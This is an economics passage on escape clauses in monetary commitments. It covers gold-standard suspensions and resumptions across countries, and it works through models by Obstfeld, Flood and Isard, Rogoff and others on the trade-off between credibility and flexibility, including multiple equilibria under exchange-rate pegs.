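Here *U* is the public's welfare in one period, during the adjustment, on gold, in the boom or with coins alone. The discount factor β is the weight the bank gives to the next period relative to the present one. Moving the terms around puts the long-run gain from trusted notes on the left and the one-time loss from adjustment on the right:

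[β / (1 − β)] (*U*<sub>gold</sub> − *U*<sub>coin</sub>) ≥ *U*<sub>boom</sub> − *U*<sub>adj</sub>

Whether a return to gold is worthwhile depends heavily on the discount factor, β. If β is 0.99, a constant gain in every future period is worth 99 times the gain in a single period, so even a small advantage can justify a painful return. If β is 0.80, it is worth only four times the single-period gain. A government that expects to lose power soon may well behave as if its β were low.

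In Newby's example, the war lasts one period, the bank withdraws all the extra notes in the next, and β is 0.99. A default means a fourfold increase in money in one period, a figure she bases loosely on the assignats, the paper money of the French Revolution. Under these assumptions, the bank can multiply its notes by at most 2.30 during the war and still prefer to return to gold. A country that went to war with 100 million in notes could issue another 130 million and would later withdraw them. If it issued 200 million instead, withdrawing them would be so painful that the bank would default.

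The exact limit depends on numbers that Newby chose for illustration, but the reasoning applies more widely. The more a government uses its escape clause, the less it will want to honour its promise to return to gold, so lenders who know this have reason to watch how much money it prints during the war. France is the extreme case. Its revolutionary governments issued so many assignats that, after a hyperinflation, they cancelled all 44 billion of them in 1796.

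Newby contrasts this with Britain and the United States, where she writes that the authorities began withdrawing notes as soon as peace came, but that account is too simple. Congress halted the American withdrawal after less than two years, and the Bank of England was still adding to its holdings of public debt in 1818. The model also assumes a single central bank that acts in everyone's interest. It has no debtors and creditors, so it leaves out conflicts like the one Hayes won by one vote.

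Events in Chile and Spain also cast doubt on the extreme punishment in Newby's model. Chile's government made banknotes inconvertible in 1878 and didn't restore convertibility for 17 years. Spain ended convertibility in 1883 and never restored it. People in both countries kept using paper money. If something did push governments back to gold, it was probably a milder penalty, such as more expensive foreign loans.

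### Core and peripheral countries

*The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1994) covers 21 countries from the early nineteenth century to the 1930s, which it divides into four core countries (Britain, France, Germany and the United States) and 17 peripheral ones. "Specie" means gold or silver coin, and many of these countries were on silver or both metals before they moved to gold. The table lists some of the longer suspensions from the paper.

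| Country | Payment stopped | Circumstances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1862 | Civil War | Old price in 1879 |
| Italy | 1866 | War with Austria and budget deficits | Old price in 1883 or 1884 |
| France | 1870 | War with Prussia | Old price in 1878 |
| Argentina | 1876 | Political unrest and budget deficits | Old price in 1883, for less than two years |
| Chile | 1878 | Bank runs after bad harvests | Lower value in 1895, for three years |
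| Spain | 1883 | Money leaving the country | No return |
| Brazil | 1889 | Revolution | New parity in 1906 |
| Portugal | 1891 | End of foreign loans | Lower value in 1931, for two months |
| Italy | 1894 | Budget deficits and unlawful note issues | Lower value in 1927 |
| France | 1914 | First World War | Much lower value in 1928 |
| Sweden | 1914 | First World War | Old price in 1924 |

Before 1914, the countries in the table that left gold because of a war usually returned at the old price, while most of those that left because of budget or trade problems did not. One likely reason is that spending falls by itself when a war ends, and the government can use the savings to retire its notes. A weak tax system or a fall in the price of a country's main export can last for decades, so the circumstances that caused the suspension may never go away.

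According to Bordo and Schwartz, the core countries all held to gold between 1880 and 1914. But the division between core and periphery exaggerates the difference, because ten of the 17 peripheral countries also held to gold after adopting it. Australia, Canada, the four Scandinavian countries, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland did so until the First World War, and Japan did so from 1897 to 1917. Failures to hold to gold were concentrated in the other seven: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain.

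Bordo and Schwartz attribute the difference mainly to economic development. The reliable countries had industrialized, had stable governments, and were run by groups that benefited from steady money. Their economies were also more varied, while Brazil depended heavily on coffee and rubber, and its external position deteriorated quickly when the prices of both fell in 1913. Chile depended on nitrate and copper. A country that relied on so few exports could follow cautious policies and still run out of gold.

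Their statistics give this explanation only partial support. Between 1881 and 1913, money growth was much more erratic in the three Latin American countries than in the core, with an average standard deviation of 15.9 percentage points against 3.8. Government deficits averaged 2.3 percent of national product in the Latin American countries and 0.8 percent in the core. But the southern European countries with data, which were among the worst at staying on gold, had an average deficit of only 0.6 percent. Australia, which never suspended convertibility before the war, had by far the largest deficit, at 15.1 percent, though this may partly reflect how it kept its accounts.

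Bordo and Schwartz also tried to separate bad luck from bad policy. They used a statistical model that splits unexpected changes in output and prices into supply shocks, which change output permanently, and demand shocks, which change it temporarily. Bad harvests and new technology should appear mostly as supply shocks, and government policy mostly as demand shocks. During the classical gold standard, supply shocks were about 1.4 times as large in the less developed group as in the more developed one, and demand shocks were almost twice as large.

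This suggests that the weaker countries had both worse luck and less steady policies. The grouping makes the result less clear, however, because Italy is in the more developed group and Australia, Denmark and Norway are in the other. Bordo and Schwartz also warn that the method can misclassify one kind of shock as the other. They do not claim to know whether gold made policy steadier or steady conditions made gold easier to keep.

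The same uncertainty applies to the idea that countries stayed on gold to keep the trust of foreign lenders. Bordo and Schwartz examined how much British investors paid in each year on new Argentine and American securities. Payments to Argentina were higher on average when it was on gold, but they also recovered strongly between 1886 and 1889, soon after its second suspension. Investors therefore seem to have cared more about the country's growth than about its currency.

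The American figures don't support the idea either. British payments rose more in the two years after the Resumption Act than at any other time between 1865 and 1914. But they averaged $145 million a year over the whole suspension after 1865, and $59 million in the first 11 years back on gold. Two or three exceptional years could account for much of that gap, but the figures show no lasting reward for returning.

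In some countries foreign loans came first and made it possible to stay on gold. Portugal ran budget deficits for most of the years from 1854 to 1891 but had no trouble with convertibility, because it could borrow and because emigrants in Brazil sent money home. It stopped gold payments in 1891 when the loans stopped. Japan fought Russia in 1904 and 1905 without suspending, which Bordo and Schwartz attribute to foreign capital. Convertibility could not reassure lenders to such countries, because it would last only as long as they kept lending.

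After 1914, even core countries did not always keep to their old gold parities. France returned to gold in 1928 at a small fraction of the franc's old value. Bordo and Kydland cite the economic historian Barry Eichengreen's explanation that French debtors and creditors fought to a compromise, while in Britain the creditors won. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt devalued the dollar to raise American prices, without a war to justify it. Gold later settled at $35 an ounce, and the promise the Treasury had honoured in 1879 ended.

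### Italy's two suspensions

Italy is the hardest of these countries to classify. According to Bordo and Kydland, it joined the gold standard in 1865. It left in May 1866, when it went to war with Austria. The war ended within months, but Italy did not resume gold payments for about 17 years, because the government kept running deficits. Bordo and Kydland quote the economists Michele Fratianni and Franco Spinelli, who concluded that Italian politicians had no difficulty abandoning gold when it interfered with their spending.

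Better budgets made it possible for Italy to return to convertibility in the 1880s, but Bordo and Schwartz note that in practice paper money could be converted only into silver, because the mint overvalued it. Italy suspended again in 1894, this time without a war. Its public finances had deteriorated and its banks had issued more notes than the law allowed. It spent only 14 of the 52 years before the First World War on a metallic standard.

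Then the government began to act as though it were on gold. Money grew slowly, the budget was often in surplus, and by 1903 the lira was close to its old rate against the French franc. It stayed there until 1914, though the government made no legal promise to convert it into gold. Bordo and Kydland take this as a sign that the gold standard mattered a great deal to the Italian authorities. It could equally show that they liked stable money but preferred not to be bound by a commitment. When the First World War began, Italy had no promise to suspend, and it returned to gold in 1927 with the lira at a lower value.

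Investors noticed the changes. Bordo and Kydland compare the yields on Italian and French government bonds, after allowing for exchange rate movements. The extra return on Italian bonds averaged more than 2 percent a year during the first suspension and close to zero in the ten years on gold. It returned to about 2 percent after 1894 and fell to half a percent after 1902.

They offer these numbers as evidence that the commitment to gold was credible. The high premium during the first suspension suggests otherwise, since investors who regarded the suspension as a temporary wartime measure should not have needed so much compensation. The low premium after 1902 is also weak support, because Italy was off gold at the time. Good budgets seem to have reassured lenders at least as much as convertibility did. The calculation also assumes that investors correctly foresaw every change in the exchange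 rate. The remaining premium therefore mostly reflects other dangers, such as outright default, and is little evidence of whether people expected the lira to return to gold.

### Clause or default?

Historians, like lenders, find it hard to tell a temporary suspension from a permanent one. If historians call every suspension that ended in a return to gold an escape clause, and every other suspension a breach, nothing could disprove the theory that governments followed a contingent rule.

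Some of the classifications look convenient. War was supposed to be the main emergency that justified suspension, yet Bordo and Schwartz accept the French suspension of 1848, which followed a revolution, as a valid use of the clause. They add that the public "probably" saw financial crises as permissible too. Bordo and Kydland count British and American delays in returning to gold as discretion but treat the eventual returns as proof that the rule mattered. They even cite Italy as support, though it was off gold for most of the period. With so much room for interpretation, a country's later conduct is not enough to show whether people understood the rule in advance.

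Market prices are more useful because investors set them before anyone knew the outcome. If the public had regarded the greenbacks as a plain default, greenback bonds should have yielded more than gold bonds, but Calomiris found that they yielded less. These bonds also make a better test than the Italian figures because both kinds came from American borrowers, so the difference in yield mainly reflects the currency they paid in. An Italian and a French bond differ in the borrower as well.

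The daily price of gold supports the same reading. *Greenback-Gold Returns and Expectations of Resumption, 1862-1879* treats this price as a floating exchange rate that would eventually return to the old parity. If people believe in that return, each piece of news should move the price less once the government has committed itself to a date. The price did become less volatile after the Resumption Act of 1875, as one would expect if investors took the act seriously, though the drop could have had other causes.

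The 1890s suggest that investors in a rising country like the United States were not simply optimistic. Supporters of silver coinage kept campaigning after 1879, and in 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Silver Purchase Act, which added so much money that it threatened convertibility. In *Greenback Resumption and Silver Risk*, Calomiris attributes the dollar's discount for future delivery in that decade to a substantial risk of a new suspension. The United States stayed on gold throughout, so investors were capable of doubting a promise that the government went on to keep.

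Estimates of how much they doubted it vary. Bordo and Kydland cite a study by Vittorio Grilli that put the chance of a speculative attack on the dollar at just over 6 percent at the height of the agitation in 1893. This is low for a year that also had a banking panic, but it measures the risk of a sudden run rather than a slow political drift towards silver.

The price evidence is therefore a fairly strong reply to the charge of hindsight for the United States after 1869. Bordo and Kydland offer no comparable figures for Argentina, Chile or Spain, where a lender most needed to know whether a suspension was temporary. Prices also don't show which safeguard investors were relying on. A greenback holder in 1877 may have trusted the wartime rule, the Resumption Act, the Treasury's growing gold reserve or the election of Hayes, any of which would have raised the note's value.

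## How much credibility is flexibility worth?

Obstfeld's 1991 model of a currency peg measures the benefit of an escape clause in a bad year and its harm in every other year on the same scale. The emergencies in the model are shocks to employment rather than wars, and these shocks occur every period and vary in size.

### Wages, shocks and devaluation

Workers and firms in the model agree on wages one period ahead. A shock then hits employment, and the government observes it before deciding whether to change the exchange rate. Foreign prices stay constant, so a 1 percent devaluation raises domestic prices by 1 percent. An unexpected devaluation therefore raises employment, just as surprise inflation does.

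With π for the actual devaluation and π<sup>e</sup> for the one that wage setters expected, the loss in a single period is

*L* = α(*k* + *u* + π<sup>e</sup> − π)² + θπ²

The other symbols have these meanings:

- *k* is the employment distortion, the shortfall from the government's employment target in a normal period. Income taxes and unemployment benefits are common explanations for it.
- *u* is the shock. It averages zero, has a standard deviation of σ, and reduces employment when it is positive.
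- α is the weight on employment, and θ is the weight on inflation.
- λ = α/(α + θ) is the government's willingness to accommodate, meaning the share of any shortfall that it will offset by devaluing.

Obstfeld measures *k* and *u* by the size of the surprise devaluation that would cancel them. A *k* of 0.75 percent means that prices would have to rise 0.75 percent more than expected to bring employment up to target. At his value of 3 for α, employment is then about 1.3 percent below target.

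Under discretion, the government takes wages as given and chooses π = λ(π<sup>e</sup> + *k* + *u*). Suppose λ is 0.5, *k* is 0.75 percent and there is no shock. If nobody expected a devaluation, the government would devalue by 0.375 percent. Wage setters can work this out, so they ask for 0.375 percent more, and the government would then want to devalue by about 0.56 percent. Expectations settle only when

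π<sup>e</sup> = λ*k* / (1 − λ)

which is 0.75 percent here. On average the government now devalues by exactly the amount that wages already allow for, so average employment is no higher. All that the country gains from discretion is a response to shocks.

A government that could bind itself perfectly would keep this response and drop the rest. Its best rule is π = λ*u*, which offsets part of each shock and ignores *k*. Devaluations and revaluations cancel out over time, so wage setters expect neither. Under a rigid peg, π is always zero. The average losses are:

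- full commitment: α*k*² + (1 − λ)ασ²
- discretion: α*k*² + (1 − λ)ασ² + θλ²*k*² / (1 − λ)²
- rigid peg: α*k*² + ασ²

All three formulas contain α*k*², because no exchange-rate policy can remove the distortion on average. Discretion adds a loss from useless inflation, and the peg adds a loss from not offsetting shocks, so discretion is better than a rigid peg when σ² is greater than *k*²/(1 − λ). A government should float if its distortion is small and its shocks are large, and peg in the opposite case.

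### An exit for extreme shocks

Under a rule-bound clause, the government has discretion only when a shock exceeds stated limits. Obstfeld's numerical examples allow only devaluation, so there is one limit to choose, which is how large a bad shock must be before the government can use the clause.

If the clause opens with probability *p*, and the average shock on those occasions is *m*, wage setters expect a devaluation of

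π<sup>e</sup> = λ*p*(*k* + *m*) / (1 − λ*p*)

They build this into wages in every period, including those in which the peg holds. Lowering the limit therefore lets the government soften a few more shocks, but it also raises wages a little in all circumstances. The best limit is the one at which the gain from softening more shocks equals the loss from higher wages.

In Obstfeld's first example α is 3, λ is 0.5 and *k* is 0.75 percent. Shocks range from −3 to 3 percent, small ones are the most common, and σ is 1.22 percent. The best escape clause applies when the shock exceeds 0.63 percent, which happens 31.2 percent of the time.

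| Arrangement | Average devaluation per period | Average loss | Equivalent rise in σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 0 | 3.94 | 0 |
| Best escape clause | 0.40% | 5.23 | 25.6% |
| Discretion | 0.75% | 5.63 | 32.3% |
| Rigid peg | 0 | 6.19 | 41.4% |

The average losses come from putting Obstfeld's values, in percent, into the formulas, and they mean little by themselves. The last column is his own measure, which is how much more variable shocks would have to be for a government with full commitment to do as badly as the arrangement in question. For the best clause it is 25.6 percent, so a government with that clause does as badly as one with full commitment in an economy where σ is 1.54 percent instead of 1.22.

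With no shock, the shortfall is *k*, or 0.75 percent, under a rigid peg. The clause raises it to 1.15 percent, because wages include an extra 0.40 percent for a devaluation that has not happened. With a shock of 2 percent, the shortfall under the peg is 2.75 percent, while a government with the clause devalues by about 1.6 percent and is left with a shortfall of about 1.6 percent.

Flexibility is worth the lost credibility here, but the gain over plain discretion is fairly small. The best clause is also quite unlike the gold standard's wartime exit, because it applies in almost one period out of three. It would apply less often if *k* were larger, because the government would be more tempted to devalue whenever it was free to, and wages would respond more strongly to that prospect.

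A λ of 0.5 is defensible. Obstfeld imagines a determined inflation fighter who would accept three years of unemployment 2 percentage points above normal to bring inflation permanently from 1 percent to zero. This behaviour implies a λ of about 0.74 with no distortion and about 0.50 with a distortion of 1 percent.

A legal limit at 0.63 percent would be hard to enforce. When the shock is exactly at the limit, the shortfall under the peg is 1.78 percent, and devaluing would cut the loss by about 4.8, nearly as much as the average loss in a whole period, so the government would want to devalue for smaller shocks too. Obstfeld would instead let the policymaker decide, but impose a personal penalty of this size for every devaluation. In the first example this reproduces the best clause exactly, although with other numbers the same penalty can lead to more than one outcome.

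These figures are another reason for the penalty to fall on the policymaker alone. If it were a real loss to the country, such as an overhaul of its institutions, a penalty of 4.8 in 31.2 percent of periods would raise the average loss by about 1.5, to 6.7. The rigid peg would then have been better.

### A simple rule that the central bank may override

Flood and Isard had already proposed a penalty of this kind in *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1988). They wanted the central bank to normally follow a simple rule for the money supply and to override it after a large shock. They argued for flexibility because a central bank can learn how to deal with frequent shocks and write the answers into its rule, but cannot do this for wars, sudden changes in commodity prices or financial panics, which are rare and differ each time. After the stock market crash of October 1987, for example, people broadly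 agreed that central banks should supply cash, but nobody could say with much confidence how much to leave in the system once share prices had settled.

In the model, the central bank's rule is to keep the money supply constant, and it follows the rule with probability *q*. Inflation averages *k*/(*a* + *q*) when the bank overrides the rule, compared with *k*/*a* under complete discretion, where *a* is the weight on inflation relative to output. People expect lower inflation because the bank will probably follow the rule, and this reduces the inflation bias even when the bank breaks the rule.

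An example can show the size of the gain. Suppose society cares equally about inflation and output (*a* = 1), *k* is 1 percent, and shocks are equally likely to take any value between −2 and 2 percent. Flood and Isard's formula for the best mixture is

*q*² + *aq* − (1 + *a*)*k*/*U* = 0

where *U* is the largest possible shock. The solution is a *q* of 0.62, so the bank overrides the rule for any shock above about 1.24 percent in either direction. The average loss is 2.06, against 2.33 under the rigid rule and 2.67 under discretion. Average inflation is about 0.24 percent, compared with 1 percent under discretion. If the largest possible shock were no bigger than the distortion, the bank should never override the rule.

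Using this calculation to support the argument from ignorance is somewhat awkward, because finding the best *q* requires knowing how the shocks are distributed, and the case for discretion was that nobody does. Flood and Isard admit this tension in a note and add that people would disagree about the numbers. They conclude that a country may have to find the right penalty by experiment, which would be slow if large shocks come once in twenty years. Their companion paper, *Simple Rules, Discretion and Monetary Policy* (1989), extends the result to rules that already respond to some shocks.

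The penalty in the 1988 paper falls on the central bank, and Flood and Isard suggest smaller bonuses or "endless Congressional testimony". They say it makes little difference to their example if society bears the penalty instead. Obstfeld's position is more convincing, at least for a clause that is used often, because a penalty that the country bears every third period can cancel the whole gain from flexibility.

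### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested that society could do without penalties by giving full discretion to a "conservative" central banker, one who puts more weight on stable prices than the public does. Wage setters expect less inflation from such a person and ask for smaller rises.

If we apply this proposal to Obstfeld's first example, a banker who gives inflation twice the public's weight has a λ of one third. Average inflation falls from 0.75 to about 0.38 percent, and the average loss, by the public's own standards, falls to 4.61. On Obstfeld's scale, that loss is equivalent to a 14 percent rise in σ, much better than the 25.6 percent for the best clause. The banker responds a little to every shock in both directions, while the clause allows no response to most shocks and is used only for bad ones.

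Rogoff's arrangement has no penalty, but the public bears larger swings in employment because the banker does too little about each shock. The resulting loss grows with the square of the shock. In the example, it is about 0.2 for a shock of 1 percent, 1.5 for 3 percent, and 13.5 for 9 percent, which is well outside Obstfeld's range. A conservative banker is therefore a good choice for ordinary years but a poor one for a catastrophe.

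Flood and Isard draw the opposite conclusion and would want to appoint someone whose preferences are close to the public's. Under their mixed strategy, the rule already restrains inflation in normal times. The central bank uses its judgment only in abnormal times, when someone with those preferences will respond fully.

In 1992 Susanne Lohmann combined Rogoff's conservative central banker with an escape clause. The government appoints the banker but can override the banker's decisions if it accepts a penalty. When a shock is small, overriding is not worth the penalty, and the banker sets policy freely. When a shock is large, the banker knows the government would otherwise step in, and moves policy just close enough to what the government wants that it never overrides.

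To use Obstfeld's numbers again, suppose the banker has a λ of one third, the government has a λ of one half, and an override adds 1 unit to the government's loss. If employment would fall short by 2 percent with the exchange rate unchanged, the banker would devalue by 0.67 percent and the government would prefer 1 percent. Overriding would gain the government only 0.67 units, less than the 1 unit it would lose, so the government does not override. If the shortfall were 4 percent, the banker would want to devalue by 1.33 percent and the government by 2 percent, and an override would gain the government 2.67 units. The banker prevents the override by devaluing 1.59 percent, which leaves the government with no more than 1 unit to gain.

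In Obstfeld's scheme and in Flood and Isard's, each use of the escape clause imposes a penalty on someone. The penalty in Lohmann's scheme works only as a threat, so who would bear it matters less as long as the central banker judges the government correctly.

Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that a government could set this up. It would have to choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override precisely. People would also have to believe that the government will override the banker in a crisis and only then, which is a lot to expect when they did not trust its promises in the first place. And since nobody can define an extreme shock exactly, an opportunistic government may override the central bank in circumstances that are not extreme.

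They report a related objection to contracts that would fine a central bank for inflation above its target. A government has to collect the fine, and if it would like some surprise inflation, it has a reason not to. The contract then only moves the problem from the central bank to the government. The objection applies equally to Obstfeld's penalties and to Flood and Isard's, since both assume that someone will impose them.

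Mihov and Sibert's own proposal is a committee of two central bankers who serve overlapping two-period terms. Some bankers are hawks, who always vote for zero inflation. Others are doves, who would like to respond to shocks and to exploit surprise inflation, and the public cannot tell which is which. A new dove who votes for inflation reveals that she is a dove and loses the later benefit of being mistaken for a hawk, so she does it only when the shock is large. The committee therefore tends to keep inflation at zero in ordinary times and to respond in emergencies, much as if it had an escape clause, without anyone having to impose one.

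The individual dove who uses this implicit exit loses reputation. In Mihov and Sibert's simulations, when shocks are just variable enough for discretion and a zero-inflation rule to do equally well, the committee does better than both, whatever the proportion of hawks. When shocks are much larger, discretion can do best. The result also depends on having hawks who would not make an exception even in a disaster.

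### How costly should breaking the promise be?

All these schemes assume that society designs the penalty. In practice a government usually picks the strength of its own promise, for example by announcing a peg "for the time being" or by writing it into law. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) treats this choice as a decision about how large a penalty the government would face for a later retreat. A stronger commitment convinces more people but increases that penalty.

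They assume two types of policymaker. A dependable one pays a cost *bc* for abandoning the peg, where *c* is the strength of the commitment, from 0 to 1, and *b* is the cost at full strength. An undependable one makes the same announcement and pays nothing. The public knows only the probability that it is dealing with the dependable type. That policymaker will devalue when

*x* > √(2*hbc*)

where *x* is the current importance of extra output, which jumps in a balance-of-payments crisis, and *h* is the dislike of inflation. Doubling the cost of retreat thus raises the limit by only about 41 percent.

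When every value of *x* up to some maximum is equally likely, the best choice is always either full commitment or none. Cukierman and colleagues note that a partial commitment can be best under other distributions. In the uniform case, their equations imply that if the public is 80 percent sure that the policymaker is dependable, full commitment is better than none only if the chance of having to break it is below one in six. If the public is no more than half sure, full commitment is never better. Governments with poor reputations in unstable economies, which seem to need a strong promise most, therefore have good reason not to make one. Cukierman and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why Latin American countries with high inflation had not adopted the US dollar.

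Chile is their main example of a promise that was costly to break. In June 1979 its government fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar, while inflation was still above 35 percent a year. Inflation slowed but stayed well above foreign levels, so Chilean goods became steadily more expensive. By 1981 the current account deficit had reached about 17 percent of national output. Real interest rates reached 58 percent, mainly because people already expected a devaluation. The government kept the peg until June 1982, when a sharp fall in the copper price and a reduction in foreign lending left it little choice but to devalue.

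Output fell 14 percent that year. The government also compensated firms and banks that had borrowed in dollars because they trusted its promise, and the central bank's losses averaged 10 percent of national output between 1982 and 1985. Cukierman and colleagues think an earlier devaluation would have cost less, and that the government waited because it had made breaking its promise so damaging to itself.

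The Chilean episode fits the model's prediction that a strong commitment delays the exit. It fits much less well with the assumption that only the policymaker bears the cost *bc*, since workers, borrowers and taxpayers bore most of the damage. In Brazil, the cost was closer to a private political one. The government introduced a fixed exchange rate and a price freeze in February 1986, kept them despite shortages and a growing black market, and changed course only after the November election.

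A government can also benefit from waiting to commit. *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) models a government that can keep its discretion this year and still adopt a rule next year, but can't reverse the rule once it is adopted. Waiting is therefore valuable, like an option to buy something later. In the paper's numerical example, a rule kept forever is always better than discretion kept forever, yet a government that can wait chooses discretion in 30.1 percent of cases, whenever the current shock is large. The delay is usually short, and the chance that it lasts five years is only about 1 in 400. When Haubrich and Ritter also let a government abandon a rule at a loss, it is slow to abandon the rule for the same reason.

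### A promise that might lapse

Credibility can be partial. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) measures how much of the benefit of perfect commitment remains when people believe the promise may lapse. In its model, a new central banker takes over each quarter with a fixed probability, drops the old plan and announces a new one. If the chance is one in six, a plan lasts six quarters on average. Full commitment is the case where the plan lasts forever, and discretion is the case where it lasts one quarter.

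Some models leave out Obstfeld's distortion, so their central bank never tries to push employment above its normal level. Commitment still helps, because it changes what firms expect. Suppose firms' costs jump for one quarter. A central bank with full commitment promises a mild recession that will continue after the shock has passed. Firms that believe this expect weaker prices later and raise their own prices less today, so the bank needs a smaller recession at the start. After the shock, the bank would prefer to end the recession immediately, and a new central banker does so.

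Most of the benefit of full commitment requires only modest credibility. A plan that people expect to last six quarters delivers 75 percent of that benefit, and one they expect to last 14 quarters delivers 90 percent. These figures assume that society puts about a twentieth as much weight on output as on inflation. With equal weights, it takes 19 quarters to reach 75 percent, though eight quarters still deliver half.

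The result is encouraging for commitments with exits, but it doesn't account for the inflation bias that makes exits damaging in Obstfeld's model. Policymakers here also face no penalty for breaking a promise, because promises lapse by chance, depending on who holds office. *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Models* (2016) treats lapses the same way in larger models and calls this a simplification that keeps the calculations manageable.

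The assumption probably makes partial credibility look more valuable than it is. In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's equations, the temptation to abandon the plan is strongest when the promised recession is deepest, after a large shock. A government that chose when to break its promises would mostly do so then. Firms would know this and discount the promise just when the central bank most needed them to believe it.

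## Can an escape clause be worse than a rigid peg?

If a government can choose when to break its promise, people's fear of a broken promise can give the government a reason to break it. Obstfeld argues that this circularity can make a peg with a carefully designed escape clause worse than a peg with no clause. In his discretionary version of the clause, the policymaker may devalue at any time but bears a fixed personal cost, *c*, for doing so.

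### When a devaluation is worth the penalty

Wage setters expect an average devaluation of δ (the π<sup>e</sup> of the earlier formulas) and build it into pay. Then a shock, *u*, arrives. If the government holds the peg, the shortfall is δ + *k* + *u* and the loss is α(δ + *k* + *u*)². If it devalues, it can pick the best new exchange rate, which cuts the loss to γ(δ + *k* + *u*)², where γ = (1 − λ)α. The government devalues when this saving is larger than the penalty. If *u*<sub>0</sub> is the smallest shock that leads to a devaluation, then

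*c* = (α − γ)(δ + *k* + *u*<sub>0</sub>)²

The penalty fixes the sum in the brackets, so if people expect 1 percentage point more devaluation, the government will devalue after shocks that are 1 point smaller.

Workers who expect a devaluation ask for higher pay, as they do under full discretion. If the exchange rate then stays where it is, firms employ fewer people, so the government gains more from devaluing. A smaller shock is now enough to make it devalue, and workers who foresee this ask for still higher pay.

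Expectations soon settle if each round of this process is smaller than the last, as in Obstfeld's first example, where the distortion is small and the government is fairly reluctant to accommodate. His other three examples are less reassuring.

### One penalty, two outcomes

In the third example λ is 0.9 and *k* is 1.5 percent. As before, α is 3 and shocks range from −3 to 3 percent, with small ones the most common. The best clause would open only for shocks above 1.44 percent, which arrive 13.5 percent of the time and average 1.96 percent. Wage setters who expect this rule expect a devaluation of

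δ = 0.9 × 0.135 × (1.5 + 1.96) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.135) ≈ 0.48 percent

The sum in the brackets is then 0.48 + 1.5 + 1.44 = 3.42. Since α − γ is 2.7, the right penalty is 2.7 × 3.42², or about 31.6.

Now suppose wage setters think the government will devalue after any shock above 0.17 percent. Such shocks arrive 44.6 percent of the time and average 1.11 percent, so expected devaluation is

δ = 0.9 × 0.446 × (1.5 + 1.11) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.446) ≈ 1.75 percent

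The sum, 1.75 + 1.5 + 0.17, is again 3.42. The penalty of 31.6 therefore supports this belief just as well as the first, and the government will do what people expect in either case. Economists call this multiple equilibria.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Rigid peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shock that leads to devaluation | 1.44% | 0.17% | none |
| Chance of devaluation per period | 13.5% | 44.6% | 0 |
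| Expected devaluation | 0.48% | 1.75% | 0 |
| Loss on Obstfeld's scale | 1.902 | 2.653 | 2.162 |

The scale is the one used for the first example, so a loss of 1.902 is equivalent to a 190.2 percent rise in σ.

After a shock of 1 percent, whether the government devalues depends on which outcome people expected when they bargained over wages. If they expected the good one, the shortfall under the peg is 2.98 percent, and devaluing would save the government about 24. This is less than the penalty, so the peg holds. If they expected the bad one, the shortfall is 4.25 percent and devaluing would save about 49, which is more than the same penalty, so the government devalues by 3.8 percent.

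The bad outcome does damage even when the government never uses the clause. With no shock, the shortfall is 3.25 percent, compared with 1.5 percent under a rigid peg that everyone believes. A country in this position has a fixed exchange rate, high wages and high unemployment, and an observer might wrongly blame the peg for being too rigid.

Whether the clause is better than a rigid peg depends on how likely the bad outcome is. Obstfeld's formulas give average losses of about 10.5 in the good outcome, 12.8 in the bad one and 11.25 under the rigid peg. The rigid peg is therefore better if the probability of the bad outcome is more than about one in three. The model doesn't determine this probability, and Obstfeld concedes in *The Logic of Currency Crises* (Obstfeld, 1994) that economists have little to say about which of several possible outcomes will occur.

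Obstfeld's equations also allow an outcome that he does not list. Suppose wage setters think the government will devalue after any adverse shock, however small. They then expect 2.05 percent, and the government will devalue even after a slightly favourable shock of −0.13 percent. If they allow for that, they expect 2.30 percent, and the threshold for devaluing drops to −0.38 percent. Each step is larger than the last, and expectations settle only when the government devalues in every period and people expect 13.5 percent each time. The loss is then about 10.7 on Obstfeld's scale. If this outcome is the real danger, a chance of about one in 80 is enough to make the rigid peg better.

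### How much depends on the government's character

The second and fourth examples vary the distortion and the government's willingness to accommodate. The chances of devaluation in the second example and in the two worse outcomes of the fourth follow from his assumptions about shocks.

| Example | Devalues after shocks above | Chance per period | Expected devaluation | Loss | Loss under rigid peg |
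|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second: λ = 0.9, *k* = 0.75% | 0.49% | 35% | 0.96% | 1.365 | 2.162 |
| | −0.06% | 52% | 1.5% | 1.504 | 2.162 |
| Fourth: λ = 0.75, *k* = 1.5% | 1.45% | 13% | 0.39% | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| | −1.23% | 83% | 3.0% | 2.402 | 1.000 |
| | −2.56% | 99% | 4.4% | 3.291 | 1.000 |

(Losses are comparable only within an example, because the scale measures each one against full commitment by the same government.)

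In the second example, where the distortion is smaller, both outcomes Obstfeld lists are better than a rigid peg. The fourth example surprised him. Its government is less willing to accommodate than the government in the third, which should make its promises easier to believe, but the same penalty can now lead to three outcomes, two of them far worse than a rigid peg. In the worst, people expect a devaluation of 4.4 percent, compared with 4.5 percent from a government with no peg.

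A λ of 0.75 is not extreme, since it is close to the higher of Obstfeld's two estimates for a determined inflation fighter. At the lower estimate, 0.50, the equations give only one outcome for the fourth example, so whether the clause is safe depends on λ, which no one has measured well.

The problem does not depend on the particular pattern of shocks. In the 1994 paper, Obstfeld assumes that every shock between −3 and 3 percent is equally likely and considers a government with a λ of 0.87. The same penalty is then consistent with devaluing either after shocks above 0.99 percent, which occur about a third of the time, or after shocks above −2.34 percent, which occur about nine times in ten.

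### The European Monetary System

Obstfeld had the European Monetary System in mind, because a realignment there was politically damaging. The system began in 1979, and its exchange rate mechanism (ERM) pegged members' currencies to one another. Giavazzi and Pagano (1988), in *The advantage of tying one's hands*, ask why a country with high inflation would join. The usual answer was that France and Italy could commit themselves to low inflation by accepting German monetary policy.

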